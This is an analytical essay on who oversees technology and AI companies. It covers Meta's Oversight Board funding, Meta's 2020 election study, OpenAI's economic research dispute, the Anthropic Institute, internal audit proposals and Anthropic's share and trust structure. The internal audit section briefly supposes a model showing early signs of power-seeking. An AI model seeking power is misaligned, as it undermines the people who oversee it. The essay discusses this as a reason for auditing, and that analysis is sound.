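The Board next warned, in March 2026, that Community Notes were not a proper substitute for fact-checking and could endanger human rights if Meta expanded them globally. Tech Brew reports that about 900 notes were published in the first six months of the American programme, while fact-checkers labelled roughly 35 million posts in the European Union over the same period. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because software can attach one fact-check to many copies of a claim. Even so, 900 notes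 in half a year is very few for a country the size of the United States.

By September Meta was planning to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. The Board again saw both benefits for free expression and risks, according to the German financial news site FinanzNachrichten (2026). A test is more cautious than the global expansion that had worried the Board, but the Board could not stop the test or set binding conditions for it.

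### Funding

Meta has financed the Board through a series of separate commitments:

| Announced | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million |
| 2022 | $150 million |
| 2024 | At least $30 million a year for three years |
| May 2026 | $13 million |

The 2024 figure is annual, so the commitment totals at least $90 million. When the Oversight Board announced the $150 million, it emphasised that the money was irrevocable and that the trust could spend it only on the Board's work. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) cites an Engadget report that the Board had received over $280 million from Meta. The first two contributions alone add up to that amount, so the figure does not show how much of the 2024 commitment Meta has paid.

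In spring 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. According to Platformer's sources, the company had already cut funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff expected another round of layoffs. Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. Whether the cuts broke the 2024 promise depends on how far Meta's earlier payments had exceeded the $30 million minimum.

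About a month later, the Board announced additional funding from Meta. Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the contribution would secure its operations through 2028. He did not state the sum, but MediaPost and heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* both report $13 million, which is 43% of the minimum for a single year under the 2024 commitment. Tolomia, again citing Engadget, adds that the Board had received only half of a reduced allocation for 2028 because talks about its future were unfinished.

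The timing might suggest that Meta was punishing the Board for its criticism, but Platformer gives other plausible reasons. Meta was cutting costs to pay for AI infrastructure and moving much of its moderation from people to automated systems. Those pressures might have led it to reduce the Board's budget even without the criticism. The trust agreement lets Meta refuse new money without giving a reason, so it did not have to show which motive it had.

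### What the trust did and did not prevent

Supporters of the Board can point to changes that Meta might never have made without it. Facebook replaced an indefinite suspension with a fixed one, explained more about cross-check and revised its labels for AI-generated content. The Board also kept criticising Meta after the funding talks became public. Its first ruling on permanent account bans, issued in June 2026, called for clearer rules and a fair appeals process, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026). Its October statement on elections was blunter. On 2 December, the Board announced another case about a disabled account in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026).

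The opposing view is that Meta can influence the Board without interfering, because it can stop funding it. Members know that the Board's survival depends on Meta's next funding decision, and they may choose milder cases or recommendations without being asked. Carozza's announcement, which praised Meta's leadership in supporting independent scrutiny, could be sincere or a courtesy to a funder the Board depends on. The Board's published criticism of Meta counts against the strongest version of this view, that Meta controls what the Board says. It does not rule out subtler influence, because nobody can know which cases a more secure Board would have chosen.

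The weaker version is easier to support, because Meta has kept control over how large the Board is, how long it lasts and how much it can find out. The trust stopped Meta from reclaiming money after a hostile ruling, and the removal rules protected members from dismissal over their content decisions. These protections are substantial, and most in-house researchers lack them. But the trust could not prevent budget cuts, fewer referrals or a sudden rewrite of the policies the Board applies.

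A larger initial gift would have given the Board more security. If a trust spends only its investment returns, and these average 4% a year after inflation, it needs an endowment of

$30 million ÷ 0.04 = $750 million

to spend $30 million every year. The same return on $280 million would provide about $11 million. Facebook instead gave the Board money to spend over several years, which protected its early decisions better than its later ones. An endowment would have its own cost, since a board that became lazy or eccentric could carry on for decades without persuading anyone that it was useful.

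Taking on other clients could also make the Board less dependent on Meta. The trust's stated purpose already allows it to support reviews of content on other online platforms, and the Board has sought work with AI companies. According to Tolomia, such work would require changes to the Board's legal documents that Meta has not moved forward with. Members could leave and found a new body without Meta's permission, but they would need Meta's agreement to take the trust's money with them.

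## Technology companies' research on their own influence

The Oversight Board can rule on individual posts, but it has no power to investigate whether Facebook makes Americans more hostile to their political opponents. In August 2020, before the presidential election, Meta announced that outside academics would study that question with its own researchers. AI companies have relied more on their own staff to research their effects on society, including OpenAI's economists and Anthropic's institute.

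### The terms of Meta's election study

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 more academics to join them. Under the terms Facebook (2020) published, the company paid for the study and for its own staff's time but paid the academics nothing. Both sides had to register their hypotheses and methods in advance so readers could check whether they had reported every result. The company could read a paper before publication and remove confidential or personal information but could not veto the paper.

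The lead academic authors also had the final say on the analysis plan and the text, according to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023). The academics proposed the research questions. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Few in-house researchers have a written right to publish findings their employer dislikes.

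In most of the experiments, Meta changed what randomly chosen volunteers saw for several weeks around the election. The researchers compared these volunteers' survey answers with those of people whose feeds Meta had not changed. One experiment replaced Facebook's algorithmically ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Another removed reshared posts.

Nyhan and colleagues tested the idea that people become more extreme when they mostly see content from their own political side. For three months, they reduced such content from 53.7% to 36.2% of what about half of 23,377 Facebook users saw in their feeds. Eight measures of political attitudes, including hostility to the other party, did not measurably change. The estimates were precise enough to rule out effects as small as 0.12 standard deviations. But the experiment could not test the effects of years on Facebook,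 and it included the last weeks of a bitter campaign, when people may be especially hard to persuade.

### "Independence by permission"

Meta also invited Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the project and publish his assessment. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings and had access to emails, drafts and journal reviews. In *Science*, he called the research rigorous and trustworthy but advised against using the project as a model, because it had "independence by permission" from Meta. Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, interviewed him about what that meant in practice.

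Meta's permission mattered most for access to evidence. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them handle users' raw data. Stroud and Tucker's team refused to do this because they wanted no financial ties to Meta, but refusing made them more dependent on Meta's researchers to run the analysis. The team could check the code and watch it run on a shared screen, but could not analyse the raw data on their own computers.

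The academics also relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team of academics asked for network data showing which users were connected to each other, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data. When an academic protested that Meta had said no, the researcher explained that another team on the project was working with different kinds of network data.

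Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. He saw no sign that Meta's researchers held back advice on methods, and the academics had the final say when the two sides disagreed. His evidence therefore supports the narrow criticism that the academics, though able to judge the data they received, could not be sure what else they should have requested.

Meta also limited what the academics could study. Some wanted to design new features that might reduce polarisation and test them on the platform, but Meta only allowed them to switch off or rearrange existing ones. The project could therefore show that removing reshared posts had little effect on people's opinions, but not whether Meta could have built a less divisive Facebook. Even a short list of permitted objections can exclude an important question, because Meta could plausibly call building new features a logistical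 problem.

The order of publication also helped Meta. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments on the platform first, and told Wagner these were the least likely to find large effects. The first four papers appeared in July 2023 and prompted headlines such as "So maybe Facebook didn't ruin politics". Experiments are quicker to analyse and leading journals like them, which could be an innocent explanation for the order. The academics agreed to it, though Wagner thought Meta had guided the decision.

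Meta could publish its own account of the papers, though it could not change them. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, wrote that they added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation, though few serious critics had claimed that Facebook was the only cause. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but Stroud and Tucker objected and the company waited. Wagner and the editors of *Science* thought that Clegg's claims went too far. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) also said that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

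Meta had promised to consider the findings when it changed its products, but it did not have to act on them. It originally expected the first papers in mid-2021 at the earliest, and they appeared two years after that. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer 2023, since updated) counts only six published papers by May 2025, out of a planned 16 or 17. Wagner doubted that the first results had arrived early enough to change the platforms before the 2024 election.

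*The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024) reports that Meta had no plans to allow another round of election research that year. The company was also about to close CrowdTangle, a tool outsiders used to track what spread on Facebook and Instagram. The academics' contract protected their right to publish what they had found in 2020 but gave them no right to repeat the study. Influence on politics is ongoing, so one set of measurements quickly becomes out of date.

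### A change in the middle of the experiment

After the 2020 vote, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its news feed, many of them to slow the spread of false claims about election fraud. The experiment with the chronological feed was running at the time, and its comparison group kept the ordinary feed, so the changes altered the experiment's baseline. The paper, by Andrew Guess of Princeton and colleagues, did not report the changes.

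Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate set of Meta's data to examine news on Facebook that year. It found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from election day, and concluded that the emergency changes might explain a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent advantage.

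A rough calculation shows how much could be at stake. Set the level of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed at 100, which puts the algorithmic feed at 59.1. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them it would have been

59.1 ÷ (1 − 0.24) ≈ 78,

or 22% below the chronological feed. But the experiment lasted 91 days, of which only 51 fell on or after election day. If the cut applied only to those days, the figure becomes

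59.1 ÷ (1 − 0.24 × 51/91) ≈ 68,

or 32% below. The algorithm would still do better than the chronological feed on this measure, though by less than the paper reported.

The calculation is only an illustration, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites rated poorly for accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by accounts with repeated reports against them. A surge in false claims after the election may also have made the effect of Meta's changes look smaller than it was.

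Guess and colleagues had already written that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Heiss and Freiling (2026) write in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* that the team also acknowledged that the emergency changes could have affected its findings. That is a reasonable reply to the charge that the team had overstated its claims about the algorithm. But readers of the original caveat could not have known that Facebook had changed the ranking system during the experiment. The editors of *Science* published the criticism and, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, added an editorial to make the limitation more prominent.

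Nobody has shown that Meta changed the feed to get a better result, and it had an obvious reason to act after the election. But Meta remained free to change the product after the researchers had committed to a method. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a platform could exploit this to look better while under study. They found the discrepancy only because Meta had given academics another dataset, which it had not updated since 2022.

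Another of the project's experiments ran into a similar difficulty. For *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political advertisements from some users' feeds and planned to continue into December. Meta unexpectedly removed them from everyone's feeds from 4 November, leaving the researchers with about six weeks of data. They found that removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on voting or polarisation. The paper came out in May 2026, more than five years after the election.

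Heiss and Freiling compare social media companies with food manufacturers. A scientist who distrusts a drinks company can buy the drink and test it, but only the platform holds the data on how its feed works. The European Union's Digital Services Act tries to replace the company's permission with a legal right by requiring very large platforms to give approved researchers access to internal data. Early reports suggest that many platforms have read the rules narrowly and delayed or rejected applications without a clear reason. But the legal right gives refused researchers someone to complain to, which Stroud and Tucker's team did not have.

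### The dispute over OpenAI's economists

Much less evidence is available about OpenAI's economic research, partly because no outsider had Wagner's access. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the research team, left the company in September 2025 and later joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The magazine *WIRED* then reported that he had left because it had become difficult to publish high-quality research.

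The most serious allegations come from four unnamed people in a *WIRED* report, which beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes at length. They said that OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to the departure of at least two economic researchers. According to sources, Cunningham wrote in his farewell message of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. He declined to comment.

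Some later accounts made the message sound stronger. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports him as saying that the team was already more or less functioning as an advocacy arm. A tension between two roles is a weaker claim, and it could exist in a team that still published honest work. Gizmodo doesn't mention better evidence of suppression, such as a finished paper that managers had blocked or successive drafts from which the bad news had disappeared.

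In a memo obtained by *WIRED*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company should discuss hard subjects but was "not just a research institution". Because it also puts AI into the world, he argued, it had to build solutions as well as point out problems. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, the company also said it had hired a chief economist and widened the economic research team's scope.

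Kwon's argument has some force, because a company that predicts mass unemployment and keeps selling the product has not done enough. But if managers hold a finding back until they have a solution, the public may learn last about the problems that are hardest to solve. The company's other answer does not settle the dispute either, because a team can grow and cover more subjects while publishing less about job losses.

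The reporting line is a more concrete reason for concern. Gizmodo, again drawing on *WIRED*, says that the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane is known for damage control for politicians and companies. An executive responsible for defending OpenAI in public therefore supervises the person who manages research that could embarrass it. Under Chatterji, the team reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. The figure may be right, but an outsider cannot tell whether an equally careful estimate of lost jobs would have been as likely to be published.

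Miles Brundage, a former colleague who left OpenAI in October 2024 after leading policy research, has made a related complaint under his own name. He wrote that so many people reviewed OpenAI's output that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he considered important. OpenAI disbanded his team, which included a group of economists, and Fortune (2024) reported that its staff would move to other teams. By his account, review could discourage publication even before the dispute over Cunningham. But he was describing the burden of review in general and did not say that managers had buried bad economic news.

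Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over the introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT and explained her decision in *The New York Times* (Tech Brew, 2026). A month later she was among the first people to join the Anthropic Institute.

### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic launched the institute on 11 March 2026 (Ekpotu, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*). It combined three existing teams. One tests the limits of what Anthropic's models can do, including dangerous things, another studies how people use AI, and the third tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy. In the launch statement, Anthropic promised that the institute would report "candidly" on what the company was learning.

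Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads it, took the new title of head of public benefit. A co-founder is harder to ignore or push aside than a research manager, so his position may protect his staff from other executives. His position is less helpful when they study the company's own power, because Clark would then be supervising research into something he helped build and into the influence of colleagues he has worked with since the company began.

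Anthropic separated the institute from its public policy team, which Sarah Heck leads. On paper this is a better arrangement than the one reported at OpenAI, because the person leading the researchers is not also responsible for lobbying. But the separation is recent, and AIChief reports that Clark had spent most of the previous year on policy matters such as California's SB 53.

The launch statement contains no fixed budget for the institute. At the time, a dispute with the US government threatened at least hundreds of millions of dollars of Anthropic's 2026 revenue, and The Verge asked Clark whether he worried about paying for long-term research. He said he did not, because "people tend to buy trust" and much of the institute's research would help businesses trust the company. He described research on the safety of Anthropic's systems as "not a cost center but a profit center".

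This is a good commercial reason to fund honest research on some subjects. A bank considering Claude wants to know how often it makes mistakes, and would be angry to learn that Anthropic had hidden them. The same bank may not care whether Anthropic has too much influence over legislators. If the institute has to justify its budget by the trust it earns from customers, research on that influence will be harder to defend. Axios likewise called the institute partly "a positioning play" by a company that sells itself as the responsible AI developer.

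The institute's economists and engineers can use internal information that Stroud and Tucker's team would have had to request, but the launch statement does not specify which records the institute's staff may see. Usage data would help them study how people rely on Claude. To study leaders' control over the models, they would need logs of who gave which instructions to unreleased systems.

The rules on publication are even less clear. Anthropic's launch statement, its research agenda and the institute's main page contain no rule on who approves a paper, how long a review may take, or whether a researcher can publish a dissent. Anthropic may have such rules internally, and they may be generous, but outsiders cannot hold it to rules they have not seen. Meta's refusal to pay for another study was disappointing, but in 2020 it promised in writing that it could not block a result, and its academic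 partners could cite that promise.

Anthropic says that the institute will shape the company's decisions. It also expects the institute's work to become an important input for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of Anthropic's directors. That could give researchers an audience beyond the chief executive. But the agenda does not require the trustees to respond to findings, and it does not entitle researchers to bring them findings that managers have rejected.

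### The choice of questions

Anthropic published the agenda on 7 May 2026, and that version was still online in late August. It lists 35 topics, most with several questions. The following come closest to concentration or control:

| Topic | What Anthropic wants to study | Relation to its own power |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopts AI | Which countries and regions benefit, given that few companies develop AI | Treats the concentration of developers as background |
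| Pace of adoption | Whether AI companies, working with governments, could control how fast AI spreads in each sector | Concerns a power that Anthropic and its rivals might hold together |
| Group beliefs | What happens when much of a population consults the same few models | Covers influence on opinion but does not mention Claude |
| Model values | How a "constitution", a document on how a model should behave, affects the model | Does not cover who at the company may change the document |
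| Control of AI research | How people can oversee AI systems that improve themselves | Does not distinguish control by executives from control by anyone else |
| Emergency exercises | How to test the decisions of laboratory leaders, boards and governments | Covers a simulated crisis, not leaders' everyday control |
| Slowing AI research | Whether governments or companies should hold the means to do it | Comes closest to asking how much power a company should have |

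Other topics concern power that others hold. For example, Anthropic wants to know whether AI will make surveillance cheaper and whether large firms will use it to monitor their workers. It also plans to look for ways to let people outside AI companies study how the public uses AI, which could eventually help outsiders investigate Anthropic.

None of the agenda's questions mentions Anthropic's own power. The agenda does say that the institute intends to publish more detail on how AI tools have sped up work at the company. That information would be relevant to Anthropic's market position, but Anthropic presents it as an early warning that AI is starting to improve itself, and does not ask what a lead over its rivals would let it do.

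With small changes to the wording of its research, the institute could investigate whether Claude moves users' opinions on AI regulation towards the position Anthropic's lobbyists take, which would be much more uncomfortable. It has the model, usage data and social scientists to do so. The question falls within the agenda's topic of group beliefs, but the agenda doesn't commit anyone to studying it.

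Heiss and Freiling describe how the choice of research topics can mislead the public even if every study is sound. Coca-Cola and other large food companies sponsored a research network that critics accused of promoting exercise over changes in diet as a remedy for obesity. A study showing that exercise is good for people can be accurate, but if companies pay for many such studies and few on sugar, the published research will give a distorted picture of what makes people fat. Registering a study's methods in advance does not correct this, because the distortion comes from studies that were never done.

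A topic's absence from Anthropic's agenda does not prove that anyone suppressed it. A new institute cannot study everything, and the company's lawyers may have had ordinary objections to publishing research on competition. Stronger evidence would be a proposal that managers rejected because of its likely conclusion, or a researcher's account of being told to avoid the subject. The agenda does not list rejected proposals, so readers cannot tell whether a missing topic was rejected or never proposed.

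## Boards, trusts and internal audit at AI developers

A researcher whose manager rejects a study of the founders' power needs someone else to take it to. Depending on the company, that could be an internal auditor, a board committee, the full board or an outside body that elects the directors. None of them can help unless they can hear about the rejection without the founders' permission, and their help will not last if the founders can overrule them.

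### The case for internal auditors

Most directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should deal with this as banks do, by employing auditors who report to the board. A chief auditor tells directors how far to trust the risk estimates they get from the chief risk officer. When Schuett wrote, no leading AI developer appeared to have such auditors, though some might have had them without announcing it.

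The people who test a model for dangerous abilities are often the people who built it, and they want to release it. An internal auditor could ask which tests they skipped, sit in on the discussion of the results and challenge interpretations that favor release. Leading developers also promise in their safety frameworks to pause work if their safeguards fall behind their models' abilities. Because a pause would be so expensive, staff have a strong motive to find the safeguards adequate. Schuett therefore wants auditors to attend meetings, interview the people involved and read the documents.

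Employees could also bring concerns to the auditors. In Schuett's example, an engineer sees early signs that a model is seeking power, but the head of research wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Auditors could take the engineer's evidence to the board without spreading dangerous technical details outside the company. An employee who learned that a founder was using a model for private ends could do the same, if the auditors' charter covered such complaints.

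Schuett acknowledges several drawbacks of internal audit, including delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing its GPT-4 model in 2023, and auditors who found flaws in that work might have delayed the release by weeks or months. Few people know both AI and auditing, so a company would have to train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing. Executives can also informally influence auditors who are officially independent, so Schuett recommends using outside auditors as well.

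Executive influence is the most serious of these problems when a founder is under investigation, and, as at Wells Fargo, reporting directly to the board may not be enough to keep auditors independent. Schuett cites research from other industries that links internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but companies that pay for good auditors may be better run in other ways too. The proposal also depends on support from senior management, and founders have little reason to support an inquiry into themselves. Schuett does not expect voluntary adoption to be enough and thinks governments will eventually have to regulate frontier AI, perhaps by requiring internal audit.

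### How the auditors would work

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) set out practical choices for companies, starting from an existing mandate. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed, requires a company to make someone responsible for assessing how well it manages systemic risks, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The code lets the company decide who does the work. Gomez and colleagues suggest a chief auditor with a plan that the board approves.

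The plan could cover three levels of the company's work:

| Level | What auditors would examine | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether safeguards block harmful output | Fast | High |
| System | Access to unreleased models, logs, security and responses to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who makes decisions, who approves releases and who can override them | Slowest | Low |

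Developers have concentrated on the model level, where they already hire outside testers. Those tests give the most direct evidence of what a model can do, but they don't show whether someone could steal it or which executives can use it before release. Leaders' control over the models falls under the other two levels, which are cheaper to audit and need fewer AI specialists.

Gomez and colleagues designed the internal audit function to deal with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems acting on their own. An audit of who can override safety decisions fits that purpose, but a board that wanted a study of the company's lobbying or market share would have to add it to the audit plan.

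Gomez and colleagues compare staffing the audit team in-house, hiring an outside firm, and mixing the two. In-house auditors can protect secrets more easily than an outside firm but may be less independent of the people they audit. They favour a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The chief auditor can then show the most sensitive material to only a few people and hire an expert for a single audit. But the chief auditor would choose the experts, so a timid chief auditor could avoid hiring anyone likely to cause trouble.

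The timing matters because the technology changes quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model appears about every 110 days. A company that audited its models once a year would therefore release

365 ÷ 110 ≈ 3.3

models between audits, if it kept to that pace. Governance changes less often, so an annual audit of who can override whom might be enough, with an extra one after a reorganisation.

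Auditors would need four kinds of information. Organisation charts and policies show how the company is supposed to work, internal reports describe its procedures, and interviews and incident records show what staff actually do. The fourth kind, technical information, is the most sensitive and includes logs, code and test results. To reduce the risk of leaks, a company could give auditors different levels of clearance, have them work in a secure environment, or limit how long and how quickly they can read the files.

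These precautions are reasonable, but they could also give executives a respectable reason to refuse auditors access. An auditor who wanted to know what instructions the founders had given an unreleased model would need some of the company's most closely guarded logs. If the head of security decides who sees those logs and reports to the chief executive, the chief executive has some control over the audit. The board could instead reserve that decision for a committee of outside directors.

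### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic set its share price at $83 on 18 November 2026, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). By the time the sale closed on 20 November, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares for about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

These investors have little say in how the company is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator in October, describes five classes of shares:

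| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |
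| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's single Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the vote when the company issues more stock. A majority of the founders decides how to vote it. If they cannot agree, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share lapses if the founders' jointly owned company has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Until then, four founders who agree can win any general vote, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose.

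The founders own much less of Anthropic than they control. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly

846.8 million ÷ 0.05 ≈ 16.9 billion shares.

The founders' combined stake is therefore about

7 × 240 million ÷ 16.9 billion ≈ 10%.

The trust limits their power by electing four of the seven directors. When Anthropic created it in 2023, the trustees could elect only one of five directors, though the number was due to rise, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as insulated from any financial interest in the company. In late October, one seat was empty and four trustees were serving: Neil "Buddy" Shah,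 who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. A year is a short term for anyone who may have to anger powerful people, but the other trustees, rather than Anthropic's executives, decide whether a trustee stays. Meta can direct the Oversight Board's trustees to resign during certain periods of their terms.

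Anthropic calls the trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI. The check is indirect, because the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can advise the company and choose its directors, and they receive advance notice of certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

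### The committees of the board

Because the trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations and corporate governance. She is a co-founder of the company, its president and the chair of its board, and her brother, Dario Amodei, is the chief executive.

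Even under the exemption, audit committee members must be independent, although a newly listed company has up to a year to comply fully. An employee worried about a founder's use of an unreleased model could approach the committee, but its legal duties mainly concern the accounts. Nasdaq's rules do not require Anthropic to have internal auditors.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which is a more natural place to raise such a concern. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, and neither is a founder or executive of Anthropic. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, was the lead independent director, a role that usually involves speaking for the outside directors when the chair is an insider.

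### Changing or overruling the trust

The trust's critics have long worried that others could take its power away. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the listing, pointed to a clause that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Lawyers describing the arrangement in 2023 had called the clause a failsafe that protected shareholders from the trustees. The precaution is sensible, since self-selecting trustees could become incompetent or eccentric, but it also meant that the trustees could lose their powers if enough investors hated one of their decisions.

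Outsiders could not judge how likely this was, because Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer loops studied the company's charter as of early October. The charter let shareholders convert the trust's special stock into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent, so loops concluded that any means of dissolving the trust without its consent had to be in the unpublished agreement. A second unpublished contract, on voting, might have restricted whom the trustees could elect.

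The new share classes changed who could overrule the trust. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing to mean that the founders can do so if the employees join them. Needing the employees' support is a real restraint, because a finance officer or engineer who had read a damaging report about the founders might refuse to help them weaken the trust. But this restraint would work only if most employees knew about the report, and many of them own stock whose price it could affect.

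Once enough founders had left, the Class F share would lapse and the balance would shift towards the trust. Anthropic would then divide its directors into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so nobody could replace the whole board at one annual election. This would protect directors who had ignored an unpopular investigation as well as those who supported one.

### The route of one critical report

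Suppose a researcher at Anthropic suspects that the founders can give instructions to an unreleased model without a second person's approval, and that few people can see the logs. The example is invented, but the company's structure suggests where a report on it could fail:

| Stage | Who could stop it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the study | The researcher's managers | Give priority to another subject |
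| Collecting evidence | Whoever controls access to the logs | Cite security and offer a summary instead |
| Writing | Senior reviewers and lawyers | Delay the report or soften its conclusions |
| Safety and risk committee | Its members | Decide that the subject is outside their remit |
| Full board | The chair or a majority of directors | Keep it off the agenda, or discuss it and do nothing |
| Trust | The trustees | Keep directors who ignored the report |
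| Response to the trust | Founders and employees together | Overrule the trustees |
| Publication | Executives or the board | Keep the report confidential |

The report is most vulnerable at the beginning, when stopping it would leave little trace. If the researcher worked at the Anthropic Institute, the proposal could end up with the institute's head, Jack Clark, one of the seven founders with a say over the Class F share.

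An internal auditor would have a better chance than an institute researcher, because the board would have to decide whether to include the subject in the audit plan. The auditor would still need the logs. A summary written by the founders' staff would be a poor substitute, since the question is whether the founders can avoid leaving a record.

If the report reached Narasimhan and Liddell, it would have got past everyone who works for the founders. The two directors could question the researcher in private and hire their own experts. But they have demanding careers elsewhere, and their committee also has to consider threats from hackers, criminals and the models themselves. A founder could truthfully tell them that nobody had misused the system. They would then have to decide whether an unused power was urgent enough to take to the full board.

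On the full board, the four directors elected by the trust could normally outvote the other three. But in early October one of those four seats was still empty after Jay Kreps's resignation in May, which left three directors on each side. The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Dario Amodei would seem to have a conflict in a vote about his own access to the models. But if the proposed rule covered every senior employee, he could argue that it was ordinary company business and break the tie himself.

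A determined majority could require a second person to approve the founders' instructions. It could also appoint a new chief executive, since boards normally have that power. But the founders' votes would still decide who held the other three seats, and the founders could re-elect Amodei to the board after it dismissed him as chief executive.

If the directors did nothing, the trustees could replace some of them, but only if somebody told the trustees about the report. As far as is known, the trustees' rights to advance notice cover corporate actions, which do not include a researcher's unwelcome finding. They meet the company's leaders and the directors they elected, who would have decided not to act. A trustee who heard about the report from a junior employee would have to weigh that person's account against those of several distinguished colleagues.

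At the end of this process, public shareholders could propose that Anthropic publish the report, but four founders could defeat the proposal. According to the filing, Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. This disclosure has some value because the law required Anthropic to describe the founders' voting power in detail before selling shares. The law is much less likely to require a description of what each founder can tell an unreleased model to do.

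### The defence of founder control

Anthropic says in its filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The argument for founder control is that public investors will want a return, and some will object if the company delays a profitable model because it may be dangerous. If those investors could elect the directors, they could replace cautious ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that founders at Meta and Snap have similar protection from shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must also balance its investors' interests against those of the public. Dispersed shareholders may be less inclined to do this than people who founded the company for that purpose.

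The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. At the offering price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, so each would keep about $4 billion. The Class F share separates votes from wealth, so founders don't lose votes as they give their shares away. Without it, the least generous founders would end up with the most influence.

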